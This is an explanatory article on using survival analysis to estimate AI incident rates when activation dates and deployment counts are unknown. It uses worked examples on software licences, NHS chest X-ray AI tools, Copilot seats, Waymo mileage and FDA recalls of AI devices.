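# Estimating Failure Rates of AI Systems When Activation Dates and Deployment Counts Are Unknown

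## Incidents, exposure and unseen activation

The failure rate of an AI system is the number of failures of a defined kind, divided by the amount of use during which such failures could have happened. People outside the vendor seldom know both numbers. Companies, hospitals and public agencies buy AI software by the licence, sometimes months before anyone there starts to use it, and a regulator, insurer or researcher often learns that a particular copy was running only when it does something bad enough to report. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens, has tools for data with gaps of this sort. Medical researchers and reliability engineers developed most of them.

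Suppose a vendor has sold 1,000 licences for a customer-service agent, and 30 of them have produced a serious incident within a year. Some of the other 970 have been working all year without trouble. Others cannot fail because they are unused, either because the buyer is still training staff or because the buyer has lost interest. An outside observer cannot tell the two groups apart. The share of systems in use that have had a serious incident is 3% if all 970 are running, but 23% if only 100 of them are.

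### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Reports of AI harms could double in a year for several reasons, as Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. The systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at detecting failures or more willing to report them, or deployment may have doubled. These explanations call for very different policies, and the count alone is not enough to tell them apart.

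The missing quantity is exposure, the total time or use during which incidents could have happened. A natural measure for AI deployments is the deployment-month, which is one system in active use for one month. Ten incidents in 1,000 deployment-months and twenty in 2,000 both give a rate of one incident per 100 deployment-months.

Santoro thinks driverless cars are the one field where the problem hardly exists, because regulators can see the miles driven as well as the crashes. Hiring software is more typical. Santoro quotes an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but outsiders do not know how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose this and vendors do not report volumes.

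The same gap exists between licences and deployments. A licence is one unit sold, whether or not anyone has started to use it, and a deployment is a licence in active use. Sales figures put an upper limit on the number of deployments, but the true number can be far lower, which makes sales an unreliable denominator. The gap also adds an explanation to Santoro's list. Reports can double because buyers started using this year what they bought last year, even if sales are flat and the product is no worse than before.

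Santoro proposes that regulators and standards bodies define and collect denominators. Where they did, exposure would be known. Until then, analysts have to infer it from incident reports, which often show when the failed system went into use.

### Six licences

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells six licences on the same day, and an analyst looks at the data twelve months later. The date of the analysis is the cut-off date, T0, counted from the date of sale.

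| Licence | Activated | First incident | Months in use without an incident, by month 12 | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 1 | month 5 | 4 | both dates |
| 2 | month 3 | month 11 | 8 | both dates |
| 3 | month 2 | none yet | 10 | nothing |
| 4 | month 7 | none yet | 5 | nothing |
| 5 | month 10 | none yet | 2 | nothing |
| 6 | not yet | none | 0 | nothing |

Each licence has two waiting times. The activation delay, X, runs from sale to first active use, and the time to incident, T, runs from activation to the first incident. For licence 2, X is 3 months and T is 8 months. The number of licences sold is N = 6, and the number of those known to have failed by the cut-off date is C = 2.

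The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that a deployment is still free of incidents at time t after activation. The incident rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure among deployments that have not yet had one. *survivalGPU* (Poirot-Bourdain, Van Straaten and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definition, in which h(t) is the limit of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt as Δt shrinks to zero. The condition T ≥ t limits the calculation to deployments still at risk, so licence 1 drops out after its incident in month 5, and licence 6 is not counted because it has never been at risk.

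Either function determines the other. S(t) equals exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from activation to time t. If the hazard is a constant λ, this becomes S(t) = exp(−λt), and the usual estimate of λ is incidents divided by exposure. Someone who could see the whole table would count 4 + 8 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 29 deployment-months and 2 incidents. That gives about 0.069 incidents per deployment-month and a 44% chance that a deployment has no incident in its first year. Two incidents are far too few for a serious estimate, but the calculation is the same with more data.

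Licences 3, 4 and 5 entered that sum although they have had no incident. They are right-censored, meaning that the observer knows only that the event had not happened by a certain time: T is more than 10 months for licence 3, more than 5 for licence 4, and more than 2 for licence 5. Leaving such units out biases the estimated lifetime downward, because long lifetimes are the most likely to be unfinished when the study ends. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 lifetimes with a true median of 25, in a set-up that censors about 31% of them on average. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, gave a median of 25.09, while using only the complete cases gave 22.06.

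Truncation removes a unit from the data altogether, so the analyst does not know it existed (Hong, Meeker and McCalley, 2009, *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*), whereas a censored unit is still in the data with an incomplete entry. Left truncation removes every unit whose event came before observation began. If the analyst had started in month 6 with a list of the deployments still free of incidents, licence 1 would not be on it, and the product would look safer than it is.

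*Saddlepoint approximations for linear rank tests* (Kamal, Abd El-Raheem and Ramadan, 2026) defines right truncation as limiting the sample to subjects whose event occurs before some boundary. A researcher who has incident reports but no sales figures has a right-truncated sample. The reports cover licences 1 and 2, and nothing in them shows that there were four more.

### Three situations that share the name "delayed entry"

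Many survival datasets contain units that come in late, which is usually called "delayed entry", but the term has more than one definition. The manual for *stset*, the command that prepares survival data in the statistics program Stata, uses it for a subject who became at risk before coming under observation. *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (Brilleman, Elci and colleagues, 2020) uses it for someone who is not at risk until some time after time zero. This difference in when the risk began matters little in practice, because the calculation is the same. But the term can also cover a problem for which that calculation is useless, so it helps to give the situations separate names.

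*Staggered starts*, in which units begin on different but known dates, are easy to handle. The power transformers that Hong and colleagues studied were installed over decades, and the energy company had the installation date on file for every one installed after 1980. The analyst counts each unit's time from its own first day, so a unit that started late contributes less exposure. If AI vendors published activation logs, the six licences would be a case of staggered starts, and the figure of 2 incidents in 29 deployment-months would need no further correction.

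With *late observation*, the risk began before the records did. The same company began careful record-keeping only in 1980, so a transformer that someone installed in 1960 and that failed in 1975 left no trace. One that dates from 1960 and does appear in the data is there because it had already lasted twenty years. The usual correction takes this into account by dividing by the probability of surviving to entry:

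S(t | still free of the event at entry) = S(t) / S(entry)

A transformer from 1960 that was still in service at age 48 therefore contributes S(48)/S(20) to the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate model fits the data. One that failed at age 35 contributes f(35)/S(20), where f is the probability density of the lifetime. When the hazard is constant, the survival ratio reduces to exp(−λ(t − entry)), which leaves out the exposure before observation began.

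Skipping the correction overstates survival. Alligon and colleagues cite a finding that Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. A reanalysis found no significant difference, because the original comparison had credited winners with the years they had to live before they could win. The correction also has limits. For one manufacturer in the transformer data, 27 of 28 units dated from before the records began, and the fitted model showed the failure rate falling steeply with age, which contradicts what engineers know about ageing insulation. Hong and colleagues attributed this to the extremely heavy truncation and left that manufacturer out of their model.

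*Unseen activation* means that the analyst cannot see when a unit starts working and learns the date only if the unit fails. An outside analyst of AI licences is in this situation. For each of licences 3 to 6, the analyst knows only that X + T is greater than 12 months. The data on licences 4 and 6 are therefore identical, even though licence 4 has been running for five months and licence 6 has never run.

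Ghosh (2010), in *An imputation-based approach for parameter estimation in the presence of ambiguous censoring*, gave the name ambiguous censoring to the problem of not knowing whether a silent unit is working without incident or was never switched on. Either state would be ordinary right censoring if the analyst knew which one applied. A unit that was never switched on is censored on its activation delay X, which is longer than T0. A running unit is censored on its lifetime T, at T0 − X. But the analyst cannot tell which silent units are running, and even if they could, they would not know X for those units. Ye and Ng (2014), in *On analysis of incomplete field failure data*, point out that lifetimes in such data are neither left-truncated nor right-censored in the usual sense, so the delays and lifetimes need a joint analysis.

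Ghosh worked out the problem for goods that a factory ships to warehouses and customers later install, originally furnace components. The factory learns the installation date only when a unit fails and the customer makes a warranty claim. To Ghosh's knowledge, this was the first attempt to estimate installation and failure times together. Earlier work had treated parts of the problem. Ye and Ng cite work from the 1990s that assumed a fixed delay or took the distribution of delays from surveys and past experience. Wang and Suzuki (2001), in *Lifetime Estimation Based on Warranty Data Without Date-of-Sale Information*, estimated lifetimes from claims that lacked the date of sale.

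An AI licence, like a boxed furnace part, cannot fail before someone puts it to use, and this argument relies only on that similarity. Simulations and warranty records for manufactured goods cannot show whether the two are alike in other ways.

### What standard software does with a missing start date

Survival analysis programs handle staggered starts and late observation well, but both features require the analyst to enter dates. Stata has separate settings for when a subject became at risk, origin(), and when the subject came under observation, enter(). If the origin is an event that never appears in a subject's record, Stata ignores that subject. In R's survival package, each row covers a stretch of follow-up with a start time and a stop time. The package's main fitting routines first delete every row that has a missing value (Therneau, 2026, *Counting process and timeline data sets*).

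An analyst who leaves the start dates blank for the four silent licences therefore analyses only licences 1 and 2. These had 2 incidents in 12 deployment-months, which gives a rate of 0.167 per month and a 14% chance of a clean first year. A more careful analyst might notice that four rows are missing and enter the date of sale as their start date. The silent licences then add twelve months each, so the exposure rises to 60 deployment-months, the rate falls to 0.033 per month, and the chance of a clean first year rises to 67%. The software accepts the filled-in dates without a warning. The fivefold difference between the two rates comes entirely from what the analyst assumed about the silent licences, not from sampling error.

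The late-observation correction, S(t)/S(entry), cannot solve the problem of unseen activation because it requires an entry time for each unit, and the analyst has none for a silent licence. It also corrects the opposite bias. Late observation hides early failures, so an analysis that ignores it makes the product look too safe. When activation is unseen, the quick failures are the ones that appear in the data. For example, a deployment that began in month 7 can appear by month 12 only if it fails within five months. An analysis based only on visible cases therefore makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

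## Choosing the unit, the incident and the clock, and finding out what is known about activation

Before estimating anything, an analyst has to choose what counts as one unit, what counts as an incident, and whether to measure time in calendar months or amount of use. The unit might be a contract, a seat (one person's licence), a site, a running agent or a single query. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template in which the analyst has to name who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, the paper's question is how many US conversations per calendar year, among those in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, involve a system that encourages the user or fails to discourage them. The unit there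 is a conversation. An analyst who chose the user or the chatbot product instead would also get a valid rate, but it would measure something different.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and found two entries for 2024 that fully matched their question and twelve for 2025. But some entries cover many conversations, and one draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The entries covered 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The rise between the two years is therefore at least five thousandfold in conversations, compared with sixfold in entries.

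### One imaging tool, several rates

Suppose four hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals in England) sign one contract for a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Together they run ten hospitals, all of which use the tool for a full year. An incident is an X-ray that the tool ranks as normal but that later turns out to show cancer. The trusts and incidents are invented, but the daily volumes match those at University Hospitals of Leicester NHS Trust, which expected an AI tool to review about 100 to 150 X-rays from general practitioners each day.

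| Trust | Hospitals | X-rays a day | X-rays in the year | Incidents | First incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 150 | 54,750 | 5 | month 2 |
| B | 2 | 100 | 36,500 | 4 | month 4 |
| C | 3 | 125 | 45,625 | 1 | month 10 |
| D | 1 | 125 | 45,625 | 0 | none |

These ten incidents amount to 10 per contract-year, 2.5 per trust-year, 1 per hospital-year, or 5.5 per 100,000 X-rays. All four figures are correct, but comparing a rate in one unit with a rate in another is misleading. It is an easy mistake to make because vendors choose the unit they advertise. Harrison.ai's *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* gives the reach of the company's X-ray tool both as more than 58 NHS trusts and health boards and as more than 150 hospitals. For the same incidents, the rate per hospital is about 2.6 times smaller than the rate per trust or health board.

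Changing the clock from calendar time to X-rays read can reverse a ranking. Trust A had more incidents than trust B over the same twelve months, so its monthly rate was higher. But A also read many more X-rays, and its rate per X-ray was lower, at 9.1 incidents per 100,000 compared with 11.0 for B.

The right clock depends on what causes the failure. If the tool has a small chance of misreading each image, the risk grows with the number of images, so the natural clock is one that counts use. Other failures follow the calendar more closely, such as those that occur when a hospital replaces its scanners, the mix of patients shifts, or a vendor's update breaks a connection. The calendar is more practical for an outside analyst, because the sale date limits how many months a licence can have been running but not how many scans it has processed. An analyst can convert a monthly rate into a rate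 per scan by dividing by a typical monthly volume, but that ignores the difference between busy and quiet hospitals.

### First incidents and repeated incidents

Trusts A and B had more than one incident each, so the analyst also has to decide whether to stop counting after the first. Counting only first incidents gives 3 incidents in 28 trust-months (2 + 4 + 10 + 12), or 0.107 a month. Counting every incident gives 10 in 48 trust-months, or 0.208 a month.

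If every trust had the same constant rate λ and incidents occurred independently, these two calculations would estimate the same number. The count of incidents over a time t would follow a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the chance of no incident would be exp(−λt), the survival function for a constant hazard. With so few incidents, the two estimates could differ by a factor of two by chance.

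The two calculations give different results when some units are riskier than others. Suppose half of all deployments have 0.20 incidents a month and the other half have 0.02, for an average of 0.11. After a year, about 91% of the risky half have had a first incident and dropped out of the first-incident calculation, against 21% of the safer half. The hazard among the deployments still without an incident has fallen to about 0.039 a month, although no deployment has become safer. An analyst who looks only at first incidents could easily conclude that the product improves with age.

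A rate that counts every incident per unit of exposure is therefore better when systems keep running after a failure and the question is how much total harm to expect, as it is for an insurer. But repeated incidents at one site are not independent evidence, so we can learn less about the next trust from ten incidents at three trusts than from ten incidents at ten trusts.

Time to first incident makes more sense when the first failure leads the buyer to withdraw the tool or the vendor to fix it. The warranty methods of Ghosh and of Ye and Ng also model this time, and later incidents at the same site add no information about the activation delay.

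### What counts as activation

Activation is when the incident in question becomes possible, so its date depends on the incident. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin et al., 2025) reports that after contracts were signed, NHS hospital staff connected the tool to local imaging systems, tested it on old scans, got safety and data-protection approvals, trained colleagues and ran the tool in "shadow mode" before it went live in clinical practice. In shadow mode, the tool produces readings that do not guide care. Exposure to wrong readings therefore starts in shadow mode, while exposure to delayed diagnoses starts only when the tool goes live.

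With office software, the purchase, the start of access and the first real use can fall on three different dates. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HMRC, the UK tax authority, bought 32,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, but staff must finish a 90-minute training session before they get access.

The EU AI Act defines two terms that might appear to mark sale and activation. Article 3 of the text adopted in 2024 defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use, for its intended purpose, directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use.

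Placing on the market can happen long before a given buyer signs a contract, for instance when a vendor supplies a distributor. Putting into service is closer to activation, but it is still an act of supply. If a hospital receives a working tool in March and first uses it on patients in October, the plain wording points to March as the date the tool was put into service. An analyst who finds such a date should treat it as the earliest possible activation date and allow for a further delay.

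Announcements have the same weakness. *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024) reported one vendor's tool as available at more than 40 NHS trusts on 30 May 2024. The programme's first sites had only begun to go live that month, and by November all its vendors together had reached 24.

### How long NHS hospitals waited

That programme, the AI Diagnostic Fund, is one of the few where outsiders can see how long purchased AI goes unused. NHS England put £21 million into AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. Ramsay and colleagues found the tools in clinical use at 24 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025. The other 23 trusts were still not using them 18 months after contracting was due to end, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*.

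The simplest model of the delay is exponential, which means that a trust still waiting has the same chance of starting in every month. The share still waiting after t months is then exp(−μt), where μ is the monthly rate of starting. Setting this equal to 23/66 at 18 months gives

μ = ln(66/23) / 18 ≈ 0.059 a month

and a mean delay of 1/μ, or about 17 months. If the 66 trusts were independent, a 95% interval for the mean would run from about 13 to 25 months. They were not independent, because the networks ran the procurement and a slow one held up all its trusts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

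The constant-rate exponential model fits the November figure poorly. It predicts 31 live trusts by then, but only 24 were live. It also predicts about 17 by May 2024, when the first sites were only starting. A better model has about five months in which no trust could start, followed by a steady rate of 0.081 a month. It predicts 25 live trusts in November. The mean time to going live hardly changes, at about 17 months, but the initial delay matters a great deal for early incident estimates. An analyst using the plain exponential model in spring 2024 would have counted months of incident-free use that never took place.

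A more serious problem is where the clock starts. The activation delay X runs from the sale, but November 2023 was only the date by which the contracts were supposed to be ready. In the three networks Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, the contracts came in March, May and September 2024, and the tools went live roughly two to nine months after signing. According to Digital Health, contracting overran by four to ten months. Subtracting this from the 17-month mean leaves roughly 7 to 13 months between signature and use. The three networks may have been relatively quick, since all had started by January 2025, while 23 trusts in the programme were still waiting that June.

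The exponential model also assumes that every trust starts eventually, and later reports suggest that nearly all of them did. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article written by the consultancy KPMG about an interview with NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, reports that 64 trusts were using the tools routinely by July 2026. Under the model, about 11 of the 66 would still have been waiting, so the last trusts seem to have started faster than it predicts. However, NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* had already given 64 as the number of trusts the money would cover, so the figure may refer to participating trusts rather than live sites.

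Even the number of trusts in the programme varies by source. Ramsay and colleagues count 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, while a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* gives 67 of 137 acute and specialist trusts. Figures for use also differ. Civil Service World reports 3.2 million X-rays reviewed with AI support, but a government announcement from a month earlier, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, reports that the tools had helped more than 4 million patients. There cannot be more patients than X-rays, so the two figures must cover different things.

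Sites may also stop using a tool after activating it. One site had to stop when the supplier went bankrupt, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). An analyst who assumes the tool ran until the cut-off date would count exposure that did not exist and make the product look safer than it was.

### Seats bought and seats used

A 17-month delay would be a poor guess for office software, which rarely has to pass hospital safety checks. For comparison, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported 30 million paid business seats for Microsoft's Copilot in July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. At least a third of the seats were therefore about three months old or newer, and an activation delay distorts a sales-based failure rate most when many seats are new.

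Sources disagree about how many of these seats people use. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*, reported that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot and that far fewer came back weekly. A later news item, *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M*, attributes such figures to a leaked Microsoft memo and puts weekly use at 20 to 30% of those who paid. By contrast, Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q4 FY 2026* reports average weekly engagement on a par with Outlook and Teams. The investor site AlphaStreet had earlier estimated that about 75% of seats were in use on a given day, but noted that Microsoft had not disclosed the share.

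With 20 million seats, the memo's figures imply 4 to 6 million weekly users, while AlphaStreet's percentage implies 15 million daily users. An incident rate per active user would differ by a factor of about three or four depending on which source an analyst used. The memo is the more direct evidence, but the public knows of it only second-hand.

Firmer figures come from a smaller trial, in which the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for three months in late 2024. About two-thirds of participants used it at least once a week and 30% at least once a day, according to PC Perspective's *The M365 Copilot Assitants, Zey Do Nothing* (2025). Around 70% of them were volunteers, so use could well be lower among staff whose employer bought seats in bulk.

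Many licences for business software in general also go unused. *Why companies keep paying for software nobody uses* (Salvador, 2026) reports data from Vertice, a company that helps firms buy software. In the second quarter of 2026, 14% of the licences Vertice tracked were unused, and another 51% were for "underutilised" tools, defined as those with fewer than half of their licences in use. Taken literally, these definitions mean that at least 40% of all the licences were idle. Vertice sells help with this problem, and its data cover all online business software, not just AI.

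None of these figures measures the activation delay. Someone who did not open Copilot this week may never have started, may have tried it and given up, or may be on holiday. To estimate X, we would want the share of seats that had *ever* been active, by months since purchase. A weekly figure is more useful for estimating exposure, because it leaves out people who have stopped.

### Who can see a system start

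Different parties see very different parts of this.

| Observer | When a deployment starts | How much use follows |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that hosts the model | sees the first request from each account | can meter every request |
| Vendor of on-premises software | knows the delivery date, and the start date if it helps with set-up | knows only if the software reports back or the customer shares logs |
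| Publisher of open weights (a model that anyone can download and run) | sees at most the downloads from its own page | sees nothing |
| Outside analyst | learns the date from an incident report or a buyer's announcement | sees nothing unless someone publishes it |

Billing gives hosting providers a reason to keep good records. The Licensing Guide's *We Bought Copilot. What Are We Paying For Now?* (2026) explains that Microsoft has added usage-based charges to its user licences. Microsoft can hardly calculate these charges without metering use. Customers can see some usage data too, and the Department for Business and Trade took its figure for the share of users who were active from a Microsoft dashboard. But providers see accounts and requests, which do not always correspond to deployments. If a software firm builds a triage product on a hosted model and sells it to thirty clinics, the provider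 may see only one customer making many requests.

Vendors of installed software vary in how much they know about activation. In the NHS programme, suppliers attended project meetings and trained staff, so they were in a position to know when each trust went live, wherever the software ran. A vendor that ships a licence key and hears nothing more knows about as much as the furnace manufacturer in Ghosh's problem. Publishers of open weights know even less. One download can lead to thousands of running copies or none, so download counts are at best a rough proxy for deployments.

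The party with the most complete data also tends to have an interest in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point about driverless cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. The operator often holds the fullest record of exposure and also has an interest in looking safe. Since operators are often the only ones who can do the calculation, Lin, Guo and colleagues don't reject their analyses as invalid, but ask for open methods and independent replication where possible.

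Waymo meters the miles its driverless taxis travel, so its crashes can be expressed as a rate per mile. Federal crash reports in the US don't include mileage, and several reports can describe the same crash. Lin and colleagues contrast them with an early study that used Waymo's own mileage to calculate crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis had covered more than 270 million such miles by June. That is about the scale needed to study rare events, since Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

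Counting miles also removes the need to know when each car started, because a car that Waymo has bought but not yet put on the road adds no miles. The same holds for any clock that counts use, provided that someone records use across the whole fleet. For hospitals, the dataset *Chest X-ray AI* (2026) gives the number of scans processed each month at each NHS trust, from the trust's go-live date to 31 May 2026. An analyst with incident reports from the same trusts could divide incidents by scans without estimating any delays. The incident reports may be harder to get, because the Nuffield Trust's researchers found many trusts poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects.

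OpenAI also has metered exposure, and it has published a few results. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In the terms of Mengesha and colleagues, this figure measures exposure, meaning how many people a bad answer could harm. It is not a failure rate, because it doesn't measure the share of answers that are bad.

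The unit is a user-week, which is hard to convert into other units. If the same people made up the 0.15% every week, the share of users affected over a year would also be 0.15%. If each week's group were a new random draw from a fixed set of users, the yearly share would be 1 − 0.9985⁵², or about 7.5%. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by counting the distinct accounts affected over a year, but an outsider has only the weekly figure.

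## Writing down the likelihood, and why the two obvious calculations fail

Few vendors publish usage logs like Waymo's. An outside analyst more often has the number of licences sold, the date of sale, and, for each licence that failed, the dates when it went into use and when the incident happened. The likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of these data under a candidate model of activation delays and times to incident. The usual estimate is the model that maximises the likelihood.

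Suppose a vendor sells N licences on one day and C of them have failed by the cut-off date T0. A licence that went into use at time x and had its first incident t months later contributes the factor

f_X(x) f_T(t)

where f_X is the probability density of the activation delay and f_T is that of the time to incident. A silent licence contributes the probability that the delay and the time to incident together last longer than T0:

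P(X + T > T0) = S_X(T0) + ∫ f_X(x) S_T(T0 − x) dx, with x running from 0 to T0

S_X(T0) is the probability that nobody has activated the licence yet. The integral is the probability that it is in use and has had no incident. f_X(x) dx is the chance that use began around time x, and S_T(T0 − x) is the chance that the deployment ran for the remaining T0 − x months without an incident. The integral sums their product over every possible starting time, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which silent licences are in use.

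Multiplying all the factors gives the likelihood that Ghosh set out for furnace parts:

L = f_X(x₁)f_T(t₁) × … × f_X(x_C)f_T(t_C) × P(X + T > T0)^(N − C)

Extra information about a silent licence is easy to add. If a buyer reports activating its tool in month 3, that licence's factor becomes f_X(3) S_T(T0 − 3). If the buyer says it has not yet activated the tool, the factor is S_X(T0). Ye and Ng point out that each licence gets its own T0 when sale dates differ.

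### What the formula assumes

1. The analyst knows N, the number of licences sold.
2. X and T are independent, so buyers who start late are neither more nor less likely to have an incident than buyers who start early.
3. Licences are independent of one another, and all of them follow the same two distributions.
4. The analyst knows which family each distribution belongs to, such as the exponential, and has only its parameters to estimate.
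5. Someone reports every failure, without delay and with the right activation date.

The method also makes the unstated assumption that a deployment stays in use until it fails or the cut-off date arrives. This is reasonable for a furnace part, which a household has little reason to remove while it works, but less safe for software that staff can stop using. Ghosh tested the method on simulated data that satisfied the assumptions and on one batch of 400 furnace parts, for which engineers chose the distribution families from experience. Much less experience is available for AI products.

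### A thousand licences

Take N = 1,000 and T0 = 12 months. Following Ghosh's notation, λ is now the activation rate and δ the incident rate. Let λ be 0.1 a month, for a mean delay of 10 months, and let δ be 0.02 a month, for a mean of 50 months from activation to the first incident. Both rates are constant, so both distributions are exponential and the integral has an exact solution:

P(X + T ≤ T0) = 1 − (λe^(−δT0) − δe^(−λT0)) / (λ − δ)

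= 1 − (0.1 × 0.7866 − 0.02 × 0.3012) / 0.08 ≈ 0.092

The vendor's customers should therefore report about 92 failures in the first year. The expected numbers for all 1,000 licences are as follows.

| Group | Licences | Months before activation | Months in use without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet activated | 301 | 3,614 | 0 |
| In use, no incident | 607 | 3,067 | 4,215 |
| Failed | 92 | 307 | 386 |
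| Total | 1,000 | 6,988 | 4,601 |

Someone with the full table would divide 92 incidents by 4,601 deployment-months and get 0.02, the true rate. An outside analyst sees only the row for the failed licences and the total of 1,000. The two obvious shortcuts are the ones that gave very different answers for the six licences earlier.

### Counting every licence from the day of sale

One shortcut is to treat every licence as if it had been running since the sale. The 908 silent licences then add 12 months each, and the failed ones add an average of 7.5 months between sale and incident. The total is 11,589 licence-months, which gives an estimated rate of 0.008 a month, 40% of the true value.

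The estimate is too low because 6,988 of those months came before activation, when no incident was possible. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines it as a period when the event under study cannot occur because of the study's design. The comparison of Academy Award winners had the same flaw, and *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* describes this flaw in drug studies that count patients as treated before their first prescription.

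The shortcut can also create a false trend. In this example, the rate of first incidents measured from the date of sale rises from about 0.002 a month at the end of month 1 to 0.013 at the end of month 12, because more licences are in use. An analyst could easily think the product was deteriorating, although the incident rate per deployment never changed.

*Reliability estimation from field return data* (2009) deals with the same problem in a telecommunications product whose records ran from shipment to return. The recorded times were longer than the times to failure because they included shipping, installation and the journey back.

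Research on AI medical devices also often measures time from before the devices are in use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which 43 had been recalled. It measures time from authorisation to recall and treats the other 860 devices as right-censored at the end of the study. Starting at authorisation makes sense for studying how soon afterwards a recall comes. But the same data would understate the recall rate per year of use, because a hospital may first use a device long after its authorisation. The size of the error is hard to judge because some recalls don't depend on use. A labelling mistake can trigger a recall while the product is still in a warehouse, whereas the usage problems reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices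 generally arise only once a device is in use.

### Using only the licences that failed

The other shortcut is to drop the silent licences and analyse only the complete records. In the example, the 92 failed licences had been in use for an average of 4.2 months when their incidents occurred. Taking 1/4.2 as the incident rate gives 0.24 a month, twelve times the true value.

This estimate is too high because, as with the six licences, only the quick failures appear in the data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) describes the same problem in outbreaks, where analysts underestimate the mean delay because they miss cases whose second event has not happened yet.

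The result also depends very little on how safe the product is. If the true incident rate were ten times lower, at 0.002 a month, the vendor would see far fewer failures, but they would still come after about 4.35 months of use on average, so the shortcut would give 0.23 instead of 0.24. When incidents and activations are both rare, the average time to an observed failure is close to a third of T0 whatever the rates are, so the estimate mainly reflects the length of the study.

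A more sophisticated version allows for the cut-off by assuming that the failed licences are a sample of all those with T below T0. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16, which is still eight times too high. The estimate is too high because a licence activated at time x has only T0 − x months in which to fail, not the full T0. Ghosh describes both versions as traditional practice in reliability engineering and used the second to get starting values for simulations. In one simulation, where the true activation and incident rates were both 0.2 and the cut-off was 6, it gave estimates of 0.43 and 0.51. On the real furnace data, the models fitted this way greatly overpredicted the number of failures throughout the study period.

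The FDA's recall records allow a similar comparison for AI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025), which compiled the list of 903 devices, reports a median of 1.2 years between approval and recall among the 43 that were recalled. The paper gives this figure only as a description. Treating it as the median time to recall for all AI devices would give a recall rate of ln(2)/1.2, or about 0.58 a year. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer et al., 2025) includes the devices that had not been recalled and reports that 96.6% were still free of recalls after one year. That implies a rate of about 0.035 a year, about 17 times lower.

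Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the figure for all devices cleared through the FDA's main pathway. The 43% overstates how much recalls concentrate early, because approvals of AI devices had been growing exponentially and many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The survival figures are better evidence. Recall-free survival was 93.5% at three years and 91.8% at five, and the yearly recall rate fell from about 3.5% in the first year to about 0.9% in the fourth and fifth, so recalls do seem to concentrate early.

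If every failure is reported, the true ratio of incidents to exposure always lies between the results of the two shortcuts. Real exposure cannot be less than the time the failed licences spent in use, or more than the total time since sale for all licences sold. But here the two results differ by a factor of 30, too wide a range to be much use. Waiting narrows the range, because activation delays matter less as time passes. After five years, counting from sale would give 0.015 in this example, and using only the failures would give 0.047.

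### Why the likelihood is nearly flat

The full likelihood avoids both errors and would recover the true rates with unlimited data. With only 92 failures, however, very different models fit almost equally well. For example, fast adoption with a low failure rate produces nearly the same data as slow adoption with a high failure rate.

The table below compares four models, assuming the data exactly match the example's expected values. The relative likelihood is each model's likelihood divided by that of the best model.

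| Activation rate λ | Incident rate δ | Licences in use or failed by month 12 | Expected failures | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.013 | 853 | 82 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 699 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.030 | 528 | 94 | 0.53 |
| 0.041 | 0.045 | 389 | 95 | 0.16 |

The silent licences are little help in choosing between these models. Their factor, P(X + T > T0), is unchanged if λ and δ are swapped, so they give information about the two rates jointly but not about which is larger. Only the dates of the failed licences can show that. The true means of X and T are 10 and 50 months, but among the failed licences the averages are 3.3 and 4.2 months, less than a month apart, because X + T could not exceed one year.

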